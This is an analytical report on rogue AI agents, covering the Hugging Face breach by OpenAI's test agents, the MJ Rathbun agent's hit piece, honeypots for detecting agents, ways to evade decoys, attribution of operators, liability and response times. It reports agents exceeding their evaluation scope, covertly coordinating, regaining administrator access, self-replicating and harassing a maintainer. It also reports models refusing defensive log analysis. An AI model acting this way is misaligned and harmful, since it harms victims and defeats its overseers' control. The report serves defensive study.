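The best argument for putting accidental launches first is that they had less human supervision. GTG-1002's operators approved each move from studying a target to breaking in, but nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or knew that the agents had. OpenAI staff did have chances to intervene. In late May, a team had noticed messages between agents, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on duty decided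 that the evaluation could continue.

A counterargument is that OpenAI always had the power to stop its agents, and did so once it understood what was happening. Someone who releases an agent to run on its own may give up that power for good, so in principle such an agent is less supervised than one in a company's test environment. But the documented released agents mostly traded joke currencies or failed to pay their bills. Among agents that broke into a major company's systems, OpenAI's are the clearest example of agents acting without anyone's direction.

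### Which order matters to defenders

For defenders who hope to learn from weak rogue agents before facing strong ones, the important question is whether a deliberately launched agent or an accidental one will be the first to be both dangerously capable and unsupervised. The date of the first stunt and the number of trivial mishaps matter little.

In 2026 accidental launches seem to have come first, at least for the most capable models. OpenAI's agents found new flaws in several companies' software and coordinated for days, using a model that no one outside the company had access to. Deliberate launches remain the likelier early source of harm from models that anyone can rent or download, because a person who wants to misuse such a model can start the day it comes out, while an accidental launch depends on a rare failure.

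Each new level of ability may therefore bring an accident inside a company first and deliberate misuse some time later. OpenAI expects a similar pattern. It writes that many outside models, including open ones, will soon be as capable as those in the breach, and that others may use them for attacks. The length of the gap depends on how quickly other developers catch up and whether they publish their models' parameters. The gap could disappear if a developer published a new model's parameters soon after training it, or if someone stole them.

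## What traces agents leave and when operators are found

OpenAI came forward after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and could read its own logs to learn what they had done. Criminals don't come forward, so investigators have to work from the traces their agents leave. These traces often show what the agent did, and sometimes which model it ran on, but they have seldom led to the operator being named publicly.

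### The vendor's logs

The company that hosts an agent's model has the fullest record of the agent, including the operator's instructions, the agent's plans and the results of its commands. Outsiders see only what the company allows. Greenblatt and two METR staff members worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to study the agents behind the Hugging Face breach.

Private open-weight models and stolen API keys keep an operator's name out of these logs. An operator can also divide the work among several vendors so that none sees all of it. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker who got into more than 600 FortiGate security devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks. The attacker used one commercial AI service to plan the attacks and build tools, and a second for help moving around inside a victim's network.

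A proxy makes traffic seem to come from somewhere else, but the company providing the model can still read the requests. The hacker knaithe used a proxy for American models and set OpenAI's programming agent not to store its responses. Unit 42 points out that this setting has no effect on the records OpenAI keeps for its own safety systems. OpenAI disabled an account that it believes was knaithe's. The autonomous agent called DeepSeek's service directly, so DeepSeek could have had a record of the whole autonomous session. Unit 42 mentions no action by DeepSeek.

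### Servers, network traffic and payments

A hosting company knows which account rents a server and which machines that server communicates with. AWS's *Building AI defenses at scale* reports that Amazon's cloud business analyzes over 400 trillion network flows a day. But a flow is only a record that two machines exchanged data, which is rarely enough to identify an agent.

The victim sees more of the attack itself, including the requests that arrived, the commands that ran and the address they came from. But if the attacker uses a proxy or a hijacked machine, that address leads to someone else. An agent that works through an ordinary web browser may also be impossible to tell from a human visitor, as Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) note in a report on detecting agents that carry out cyberattacks.

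Payments can lead to a person more directly. A card payment for a server is linked to the payer's name, unless the card is stolen. Anyone can follow cryptocurrency payments on a public blockchain, which is how researchers could examine the Spore.fun agents' transactions. But the blockchain lists wallets rather than people, and a wallet can usually be linked to a name only when someone exchanges its cryptocurrency for ordinary currency at a company that checks its customers' identities. An agent that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on servers doesn't need such a company.

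### Mistakes that expose an operator

Some of the best evidence comes from carelessness, such as the file server that exposed knaithe and the open folders in the Thai case.

Harnesses can expose their users in the same way. OpenClaw has a browser-based control page, which some users have accidentally made public. Jamieson O'Reilly, who founded the security firm DVULN, found hundreds of these exposed pages with a quick search, according to Krebs on Security. An outsider could read the agent's keys and months of its user's private messages, which would often be enough to identify the user. But users can remove this evidence by closing the page, so it mostly helps investigators find careless operators.

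### What Palisade's honeypot counted

A honeypot has no legitimate users, so every visit is suspicious. But most visitors are simple scripts that try common passwords on every machine they can find, and the defender has to pick out the few agents among them.

At Palisade Research, Reworr and Volkov (2024, *LLM Agent Honeypot*) modified Cowrie, a program that imitates a poorly protected server, and ran it at ten internet addresses in various countries. The fake server's output contained hidden instructions for language models. It might mention, for example, that the password was the name of the first American president. A simple script cannot understand this hint, but a language model or a person can.

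The honeypot also measured how quickly visitors responded, to separate models from people. In Palisade Research's own tests, agents often replied in under about 1.5 seconds and people took noticeably longer. A visitor that followed a hidden instruction counted as a potential agent, and one that also replied quickly counted as confirmed. One confirmed visitor took 1.6 seconds on average. Another visitor followed the instructions but often waited more than ten seconds between commands, so it was probably a person.

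| When | Attempts | Potential agents | Of these, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results, 2024 | 813,202 | 6 | Not given |
| After three months | 7,584,034 | 8 | 1 |
| Undated, probably 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| Early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

The undated count comes from a copy of *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Palisade Research's public dashboard for the project. The latest count comes from Mittelsteadt and colleagues. By early 2026, about one attempt in 1.5 million had come from a potential agent.

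This is a useful baseline for 2024 and 2025, but it probably understates how many agents were attacking computers by the end of that period. The honeypot imitated cheap, weakly protected servers, and a capable agent may have better targets. The honeypot also recorded no new agents during the last four million or so attempts, although criminals were using agents more by then. This may be because developers increasingly train models to ignore instructions hidden in the text they read. An agent trained this way could attack the honeypot, ignore the hint about the president and be counted as an ordinary script.

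### Newer honeypots

In December 2026, Amazon's cloud business published results from MadPot, its network of tens of thousands of decoys. One decoy imitated a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Faisal (2026) reports in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* that a visitor read the descriptions of the decoy's tools and within 348 milliseconds picked out the one that supplied passwords for cloud services. It then carried out 94 actions without a typing error and tried five ways to get data out.

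Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, attributes an attempt to hack a fake AWS server to an AI agent with almost no human help. Amazon has only "moderate confidence" that the attacker was an agent, because a carefully written script could have been as fast. MadPot, Amazon's network of decoy servers, also recorded 6.2 million attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 680,000 in the first. These figures include attackers of every kind, so they don't show how many were agents.

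Honeypots can also show how stolen credentials are used. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarizes results from another decoy MCP server, which researchers ran from May to July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, and 24 exploited it. Someone later used three of the credentials stolen from the decoy on a real Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run AI models. A defender who plants credentials this way can watch a thief run models as it happens, though the thief may still be using a proxy.

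Mittelsteadt and colleagues want defenders to build honeypots for agents. These could try to make an agent reveal its instructions, or record when it pauses, since a pause at an important decision may mean that a person is checking its work. They also suggest placing decoys near things that a self-sustaining agent would need, such as powerful processors, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Activity at these decoys might be one of the few early warnings of such an agent. But they regard telling whether anyone still controls an autonomous agent as an unsolved problem.

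### Identifying the model instead of the person

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of what software is behind an attack. Its decoys don't rely on the agent obeying a hidden instruction. A decoy might hold passwords the agent is trying to get, but release them only after the agent names its model and briefly explains in writing the change it is making to the system. The agent may lie about its model, but models differ in how they write, so the explanation is also evidence of which model it is.

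Pasquini and colleagues define how well a step g in the decoy separates different attackers as

δ(g) = E[TV(g(A), g(B))]

where A and B are two different combinations of model and harness, g(A) is the distribution of what A enters at that step, and E is the average over all such pairs. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if A and B answer in the same way and 1 if their answers never overlap. As a made-up example, suppose the only difference is that model A uses a certain word in 80 percent of its explanations and model B uses it in 30 percent. The distance is then 0.5. If both models are equally likely to be attacking, a defender who guesses from that word alone will be right 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a blind guess. A longer text contains many such clues.

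The method picked the right model out of 15 candidates about 90 percent of the time when it combined the agents' declarations with their writing. Other tests picked the right harness out of four in 92 percent of runs. Some harnesses, for example, hide passwords from the model, so an agent that tries to log in with a row of asterisks gives a clue to which harness it uses.

Thousands of people may use the same model and harness, so this method cannot identify an operator. It can show a defender which vendor to ask, unless the attacker runs an open-weight model privately.

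Operators can also instruct agents to avoid decoys. AI models often fall for them, according to research by two security firms reported in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026). But an operator could add a list of warning signs to an agent's instructions in minutes, and Pasquini and colleagues cite an agent that recognized open-source honeypots 97 percent of the time with such a list, up from 19 percent without it.

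A more aggressive kind of decoy attacks the agent. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes laboratory tests by the security firm NebuSec against ARTEX, an open-source security-testing agent that criminals also use. Six decoys got NebuSec's code to run inside the agent's container, a partly sealed-off environment on the attacker's machine, in 33 of 36 runs. Code there might find files that identify the operator, but a careful operator would keep nothing personal in the container. Pasquini and colleagues consider this technique a form of hacking back and therefore unsuitable for general use.

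### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun left a detailed public record that did not lead anyone to its operator's name. The agent submitted a request to make a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used open-source program for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request, which was clearly the work of an AI. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

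Shambaugh investigated the agent himself and published his findings on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He used a method that a reader sent him to collect the agent's public activity on GitHub, where programmers share code. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the 1,100-word attack eight hours in. A person would have needed to sleep, so this is good evidence that a program was doing the work, but it doesn't show whether a person had asked for the attack.

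The operator came forward anonymously after a few days, and a later Shamblog post reproduces the statement. The operator had set up an OpenClaw agent on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts, as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator switched between models from several vendors, so no single company saw everything the agent did. The operator supervised the agent mostly through messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". The Decoder reports that the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and apologized to Shambaugh. After hearing about the criticism, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, but left it running for six days after the attack.

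The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality, which included the description "scientific programming God" and instructions not to back down and to champion free speech. The agent had permission to edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. The file contained no instructions to harm anyone.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that there was no agent and a person did everything. The agent's speed and its later apology support the first explanation. But the operator could have invented the statement and the file, and had a reason to play down their part. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, which would give a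 person a motive for staging the attack, though Shambaugh thinks the creators were probably unrelated opportunists.

If the operator's account is true, MJ Rathbun was an unintended rogue agent whose operator barely supervised it, but if the operator ordered the attack, it was a tool for harassment. It is impossible to tell which from the public record, because the messages between the operator and the agent were private. The person who made the operator's statement showed that they controlled the agent's blog by posting there, but did not reveal who they were. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them, to avoid a witch hunt.

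404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes another agent that complained publicly, writing several angry blog posts after Wikipedia's editors banned it. Posts like these make an agent easy to notice, but an operator who wants to stay hidden can tell the agent not to write them.

### How far operators have been identified

| Case | What the public knows about the operator | Where the evidence came from |
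|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | Unknown: an anonymous programmer | The operator's videos and posts |
| GTG-2002 | Unknown: only Anthropic's label | Vendor's logs |
| GTG-1002 | Group: suspected Chinese state-sponsored | Vendor's logs |
| GTG-20006 | Group: Midnight Blizzard, according to Anthropic | Vendor's logs |
| ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014) | Group: suspected affiliates | Vendor's logs |
| FortiGate attacks | Unknown: a Russian speaker | Amazon's investigation |
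| knaithe | Alias, and a city | The agent's mistake |
| Thai finance ministry | Unknown | Folders left open |
| Symantec's honeypot | Unknown | Honeypot |
| MJ Rathbun | Unknown, despite an anonymous statement | Public posts and the operator's statement |
| Spore.fun | Named: Marvin Tong and the Phala team | The developers' announcement |
| Hugging Face breach (unintended) | Named: OpenAI | The company's own disclosure |

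The operators whose names are public announced their agents or admitted responsibility. Nobody has publicly named an individual who was trying to stay hidden, although vendors have traced several groups through their logs and a mistake led to an alias. The evidence that early rogue agents have identifiable operators is therefore weaker than the evidence that they leave traces.

Companies may know more about operators than they publish. Anthropic knew that two members of one group were undergraduates, which suggests it had a good idea who they were.

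### Arrests and legal responsibility

The published reports on these cases describe account closures and warnings to victims, but no arrest, criminal charge or civil claim against an operator. There may have been some, since police often investigate for months or years before they announce anything. Many of the suspects seem to live in countries that are unlikely to extradite them to the victims' countries.

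An operator who orders an agent to hack cannot easily escape blame by letting it choose the victims. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990, it is a crime to cause a computer to do something with the intent of gaining access that one knows is unauthorized, even if that intent is not directed at any particular computer. This wording predates criminal agents that are launched and left to run unsupervised, but it fits them well.

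The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on hacking, generally requires intentional or knowing conduct. An operator who gave the agent an ordinary task and never expected a break-in would usually lack that intent. Britain's law also punishes some reckless damage, but only if the person knew the act itself was unauthorized.

Civil law can reach further because negligence doesn't require intent to harm. A court would ask whether the operator took reasonable care, for example in choosing the agent's instructions and permissions, monitoring it, and stopping it after the first sign of trouble. MJ Rathbun's operator would have difficulty explaining the six days. American defamation law also generally requires that whoever is responsible for a publication be at fault, and carelessness can be enough when the target is a private individual. A court would still have to decide whether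 someone who told an agent to blog frequently and never read the posts had published them carelessly. Shambaugh doesn't mention a lawsuit in his posts.

TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* makes a similar argument about OpenAI. Its author, Richard Werner of Trend Micro, writes that a company that builds an autonomous system, tests it with weaker safeguards and fails to contain it is accountable for all three decisions. This is an opinion about who should answer for the harm, not a statement of the law, but a court hearing a negligence claim would examine much the same decisions.

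The European Union's AI Act adds little for cases like these. Gardhouse and colleagues find that it focuses relatively little on malicious misuse of agents. Most of its duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. A voluntary code sets out extensive measures against misuse for companies that develop general-purpose models. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from its duties for users, so a hobbyist who releases an agent may have no duties under it.

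### Agent identifiers

After the attack on him, Shambaugh called for rules that would make agents traceable to their owners. One proposal is to give each agent an identifier, somewhat like a car's license plate. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe three necessary parts: a lasting identifier that others can check cryptographically, a description of the agent and who is responsible for it, and a registry that can confirm or cancel the identifier.

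In one hypothetical case, a hospital uses an agent to submit insurance claims. The agent shows the insurer a signed token that names the hospital and limits the agent to submitting claims. If the agent starts asking for a patient's old records, the insurer can see that the token doesn't allow this, block the request and call the hospital.

In 2026, there were several partial systems for identifying agents but no common standard. The OpenID Connect for Agents protocol would supply tokens like the hospital's. A system from the internet company Cloudflare shows which organization an agent represents, but doesn't distinguish between that organization's agents. Microsoft was previewing tools for monitoring agents that its customers had registered. Mittelsteadt and colleagues urged governments to agree on compatible standards and to require or encourage identifiers in critical infrastructure, such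 as hospitals and banks. Existing blockchain registries for agents don't meet this need, since many of their entries lead to no working service.

A criminal has no reason to register an agent, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect most agents that run on an attacker's own model to have no identifier. Attackers might also steal identifiers or change them often. But if enough legitimate agents had identifiers, a missing one could be a useful warning.

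Suppose 1,000 agents visit a service each day, and 10 of them are malicious and have no identifier. If 90 percent of the 990 legitimate agents have one, 109 visitors lack an identifier, and about 9 percent of those are malicious. If only 10 percent of the legitimate agents have one, 901 visitors lack an identifier, and about 1.1 percent of those are malicious, barely more than the 1 percent among all visitors.

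Identifiers would probably work best on operators like MJ Rathbun's, who want their agents to use ordinary websites. If GitHub had required a registered owner for every agent, Shambaugh could have asked GitHub to contact that person on the first day. An operator determined to stay anonymous could still have the agent pose as a human user.

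## How much time defenders have had

Defenders can stop an agent without knowing who launched it, as Hugging Face did when it cut off its intruders in July 2026. What matters is whether they stop it in time. We can write the time they have to spare as a margin:

M = H − (D + C + S)

- **H**, time to harm, runs from the agent's launch until it first does serious or irreversible harm. This is the length of the response window.
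- **D**, time to detect, runs from the launch until someone who could act notices that something is wrong. A log entry that nobody reads doesn't count.
- **C**, time to decide, runs from that moment until someone decides to stop the agent. It includes working out what is happening and, if the agent runs on another company's systems, persuading that company.
- **S**, time to stop, runs from the decision until the agent can no longer act.

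Suppose an agent will start emptying bank accounts five days after its launch. If the bank needs three days to notice it, one to decide what to do and half a day to stop it, the margin is half a day. If the margin is negative, the harm starts before the bank can stop the agent.

How much time defenders have had depends on what we count as serious harm. It also differs between victims of the same campaign, because an agent that has already robbed one company may still be a week away from robbing the next.

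### Dates for six cases

| Case | Launch | First serious harm | Detection | Shutdown | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | By 5 April 2023 | None | Not needed: the operator published it | Unknown | 5 April 2023 |
| GTG-2002 | Unknown | Unknown | June 2025 | Unknown | August 2025 |
| GTG-1002 | Unknown | Unknown | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | November 2025 |
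| knaithe's agent | 7 May 2026 (recorded session) | None in that session | Unknown | Unknown | July 2026 |
| Symantec's honeypot | Unknown | Unknown | Summer 2026 | None reported | 21 October 2026 |
| Hugging Face breach (unintended) | 8 July 2026 (internet access) | 11 July | By 13 July at Hugging Face, 19 July at OpenAI | 13 July at Hugging Face, 20–29 July at OpenAI | 16 July (breach), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |

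We can't calculate the margin for any of the five human-launched cases. Three have no public launch date, and in the other two the agent did no serious harm.

Even the available dates are imprecise. In August 2025, Anthropic said GTG-2002's attacks had happened in "just the last month", but in November it dated the same findings to June. The August text may have been written some weeks before it was published.

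The public heard of GTG-1002 about two months after Anthropic detected it, though Anthropic had told the authorities, industry partners and affected organizations earlier. In the meantime, other companies could not look for the same methods on their own networks.

Two other attacks from July 2026 give a rough idea of how long harm takes. *Cyberthreats Reach the Automated Tipping Point*, from the security company Radware, describes an agent that attacked Asian government bodies. In about four days it cracked 85 passwords, took personnel records and installed hidden ways back into government websites. Another agent spent five days probing a system that the security firm Jesta was watching. It connected 871 times, mostly for less than two seconds, and Jesta intercepted the attack. If four days is typical, defenders who need a week to respond will usually be too late.

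### The clock in the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach is the only case in the table with enough dates to calculate how much time defenders had. We count from 26 June, when, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents took administrator control of the internal server they installed software from. The monitoring alert came the next day, and the staff on duty let the ExploitGym run continue.

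Agents first obtained passwords for Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, 15 days after the clock started. OpenAI decided to stop the test on 20 July, 23 days after the alert, and blocked it the same day. In days, the margin was therefore

M = 15 − (1 + 23 + 0) = −9

Nearly all the delay came from deciding what to do. If OpenAI had stopped its hacking tests on the day of the alert, the margin would have been about 14 days. Stopping only the run that caused the alert might not have been enough, because agents in later runs carried out the attack. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and fixed the flaws it knew about, but resumed testing two days later.

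Hugging Face did better with less warning. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents' last action there came on the afternoon of Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. That was about two days after the first serious harm, so the margin for Hugging Face's own systems was about −2 days. (Radware dates the detection to 16 July, but that was the day Hugging Face announced it.)

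Two days was still a long time for agents that needed less than 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of servers. Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them or treated them as urgent, and much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its alarms now page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

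The staff then used AI models to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions, and finished in hours instead of days. But the first models they tried, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack code. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, which it ran on its own computers. It advises other companies to test such a model before they need it, which would take some hours off the time to decide.

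The agents kept operating at OpenAI after they were blocked at Hugging Face. Six days later, on 19 July, agents at OpenAI took administrator control of one of the company's groups of servers, which set off the alert that finally led to the shutdown.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, decided much faster in a similar case. On 28 July its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Radware reports that staff reviewed the agent's activity at once and stopped all evaluations. But the monitoring caught the problem late, and by then agents in 10 of 122 runs had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

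### Good defense or a weak agent

A positive margin can mean defenders were quick or the agent was slow. We can tell which by keeping the defenders' times the same and imagining a more capable agent.

ChaosGPT fails this test. There is no sign that OpenAI tried to stop it during the recorded sessions, and the agent was so weak that defenders could take as long as they liked. A capable agent with the same goals would have had days to work if defenders had paid it as little attention.

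knaithe's agent is a closer call. The targets' login requirements kept it out, and a login requirement is a defense. But nobody is known to have noticed the agent while it was running. Unit 42 learned of it from the files it exposed by mistake, and estimates that it did hundreds of hours' worth of manual target selection in minutes. If one of the machines it tried had been less well configured, it would probably have broken in that same day, long before anyone could respond.

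Anthropic's two cases are better evidence of good defense, because the company found working agents and cut them off. Its bans came too late for the organizations that had already lost data, but they protected those the agents would have attacked next. It is hard to say how many that was. GTG-1002 got into only a handful of its roughly thirty targets, and some of the others may have escaped because the agent made up passwords or because their own security held.

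GTG-2002's ransom notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, so a victim who first learned of the data theft from the note had two or three days to decide whether to pay. Banning the criminal's account at that point would not have brought the data back.

The Hugging Face breach did little damage, even though the agents were capable and the defenders were late. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agent ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. The agent could have deleted things but didn't, or at least tested the commands first. Defenders can't count on the same restraint from an agent that someone launches to destroy data.

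Of the six cases, only those two campaigns on Claude clearly show a defender stopping a capable, human-launched agent, and both times some victims had already lost data. In the other human-launched cases, defenders seemed to have time mostly because of what the agents couldn't do. Defenders can lose that time when an operator switches to a better model, even if they respond as quickly as before.

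### Copying speed and detection times

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research compared their 30 to 60 minutes per copy with a ten-day detection time from a 2024 Mandiant report. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a longer median of 14 days for intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the rise largely to more cases of espionage and of North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. Both kinds had a median of 122 days. The rise doesn't mean that defenders got worse at their jobs, since organizations found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases, up from 43 percent in 2024. Attackers announced themselves in another 14 percent of cases, usually because they wanted money, and did so in 44 percent of ransomware cases.

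Mandiant can only count intrusions that somebody detected, so the true median may be longer. Some intruders stay for more than a year. Companies often keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder they can no longer see how it got in.

Fourteen days is between 336 and 672 times as long as Palisade's agents took to make a copy. That ratio is not a sound estimate of how many copies an agent could make before anyone noticed. Assuming that the number of copies doubles every hour would be even less sound, and would give a number with more than a hundred digits.

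One reason is that most attempts fail. An agent that makes one attempt an hour for 14 days, with the one-in-three success rate of the best open-weight model in the test, would produce 112 copies. But it would need 336 suitable targets, and outside the laboratory it would probably run out of them long before the 14 days ended.

The connection between machines also limits the speed. Sending the largest model in the test, which is 119 GB, takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, a common speed in a data center, but more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second.

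A spreading agent would also be easier to notice than a typical intruder. It scans networks, moves very large files and keeps expensive processors busy, whereas spies try to limit their activity. But Air and colleagues point out that much of this looks normal at a company that works with AI, which is also where the suitable processors are.

Most importantly, 14 days is the median for one victim, and an agent with many copies has many victims. Suppose that copies appear on several machines at once, that each owner works alone, and that the chance of detection is the same every day, with a median of 14 days. The median times until the first and last owners notice are then:

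| Machines with a copy | First owner notices after | Last owner notices after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 days | 14 days |
| 20 | 17 hours | 68 days |
| 100 | 3 hours | 100 days |

A large population is therefore easy to discover but hard to clear. If the first owner to find a copy wipes the machine and tells nobody, the other copies keep running. If that owner tells the other owners what to look for, they can act much sooner than the last column suggests.

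### Five ways to stop an agent

Defenders can close an account, shut down a server, freeze money, patch flaws or arrest the operator. The table lists these from fastest to slowest, with rough estimates of how long each takes once someone decides to act.

| Measure | Usual time | Agent on a hosted model | Agent on a private open-weight model | Population of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Minutes | Stops it until the operator finds another account | No effect | Stops every copy that uses the account |
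| Server shutdown | Hours | Stops the harness, which the operator can restart elsewhere | Stops the model and harness on that machine | Usually removes one copy at a time |
| Payment freeze | Hours to days | Stops it when its credit runs out | The same, if it rents its server | Works if the copies share a wallet, but not on stolen computers |
| Patching | Days to months | Closes one way into a victim | The same | Blocks every copy that needs the same flaw |
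| Arrest | Months to years | Keeps the operator from starting again | The same, though the agent may go on running | Little effect on copies already running |

Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, or more than two a day. Each ban is quick, but finding all of an operator's accounts takes longer. Anthropic took ten days to map GTG-1002's. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude's part took one to four hours. An account that stayed active for all ten days would have had time for at least 60 attempts of that length in a row.

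Even a company that owns both the model and the computers may need days to find every version still running. OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the models behind the breach by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version running. The operators of the agent in Symantec's honeypot avoid bans by using other people's models. Poireault notes that this also keeps them anonymous.

The agents in the Hugging Face breach had no central server for defenders to shut down. They gave each other orders through public websites for sharing text and files, and through datasets on Hugging Face itself. noze counts more than a hundred web addresses that the agents used once and dropped. Blocking the websites would have inconvenienced many legitimate users.

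Defenders also have to clean a server properly. On 19 July, after the first agents had finished their work, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the first agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, but an agent with the right key could have made another.

Freezing payments is slower and depends on how the agent pays. A bank can block a card, and the companies behind the main stablecoins can freeze a wallet. Freezing its wallet could shut down an agent like Automaton, which pays in stablecoins. A server that the agent has paid for in advance will keep running until the end of the month. Freezing payments won't stop an agent that runs on stolen computers, because it doesn't pay for them.

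Patching protects possible victims but leaves the agent unchanged. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that a single patch can stop every copy of an ordinary worm, but an agent that can find a new way in is harder to stop with a patch. OpenAI fixed the flaw its agents had been using and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had begun to exploit a different, previously unknown flaw in the same software.

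Patches may also come too late. Kutscher reports that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch was available. Radware cites the Zero Day Clock project, which put the average at 21.5 days after disclosure at the end of 2025 and eight hours before disclosure in July 2026. The two figures for 2025 differ by about a month, so we shouldn't rely much on either, but both measures suggest that defenders have little time.

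These averages cover only flaws that attackers have exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months can also pull an average below zero. Patching still helps against later attackers. n8n's developers had already fixed the flaws that knaithe's agent was looking for, which may be partly why it found so few vulnerable installations.

An arrest is the slowest measure. It would not stop an agent that is already running unless the police also found its servers or passwords, but it can prevent the same person from trying again.

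### The Morris worm

The Morris worm of 1988 shows how quickly defenders can stop a population of copies under good conditions. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it on the evening of 2 November, apparently to see how far it would spread. It copied itself between computers running certain versions of the Unix operating system. The usual estimate is that it reached 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, but this was little more than a guess.

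Administrators noticed the worm within hours because Morris had made a mistake. He wanted to keep the worm from piling up on machines it had already infected, but he also wanted to get around administrators who might fake an infection. So he had it install another copy one time in seven even when a machine appeared to be infected. This was so often that machines filled up with copies and became very slow.

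Programmers at Berkeley had worked out the first steps to stop the Morris worm about twelve hours after it appeared, and most sites recovered within days. A friend of Morris sent an anonymous message that night explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. Some sites had also disconnected themselves for protection and so missed the fixes.

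The defenders were late by the margin formula, because the worm had already made computers unusable when they noticed it. But it destroyed no files, and the harm ended when its copies stopped running. Morris's arrest and trial played no part in stopping the worm. A court convicted him in January 1990, more than fourteen months after the release, and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine.

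Twelve hours is probably too optimistic for an AI agent. The 1988 worm had a few fixed attacks, so programmers could take one copy apart and know what every other copy would do. The internet was also small enough that many of its administrators knew each other. The experimental worm that Guan and colleagues built works out a new attack for each machine, so taking one copy apart would reveal much less about the next. But defenders now have automatic updates, monitoring tools and AI models of their own, none of which existed in 1988.

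### The return of Emotet

Emotet was a network of infected computers whose operators sold access to other criminals. It appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected machines over roughly the nine months to January 2021. That month, police from eight countries took over several hundred of its servers, and Ukrainian police arrested two people.

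Infected machines regularly contacted Emotet's servers for orders, so once the police controlled the servers, they could cut the criminals off from every machine at once. They also used the same connection to send the machines an update that removed the program on 25 April.

Police spent years building the case against Emotet, but it was back in mid-November 2021, about nine and a half months after the takedown. Its remaining operators still had the code and their contacts, and they used machines infected by another criminal network, TrickBot, to start spreading it again.

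The comparison is useful for agents that depend on something central, such as one vendor account, a shared wallet or a command server. Defenders who seize it can stop all the copies at once, but anyone who still has the agent's files can start over. A population in which each copy carries its own open-weight model and chooses its own targets would have no such central point. The police would have to find the copies one by one, and the remaining copies could keep spreading during the search.

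## What early cases teach about later ones

Emotet depended on central servers and on the people who ran them. A later rogue agent might depend on neither, or it might be more capable but still need an operator. Some lessons from the early cases would apply only to agents that have an operator.

### Capability and the open-weight lag

Defenders can estimate roughly how long they have before attackers can use today's best abilities without safeguards by looking at how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models.

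The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put this lag at four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model the institute tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did better on short tasks than in a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

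Its successor, GLM-5.3, soon narrowed the gap to a much stronger model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced about five months earlier. The researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but an outside cybersecurity index is roughly consistent with their findings about the model's ability. On that index, described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GLM-5.3 scores 160, Mythos Preview 165, and the best closed models of October 171.

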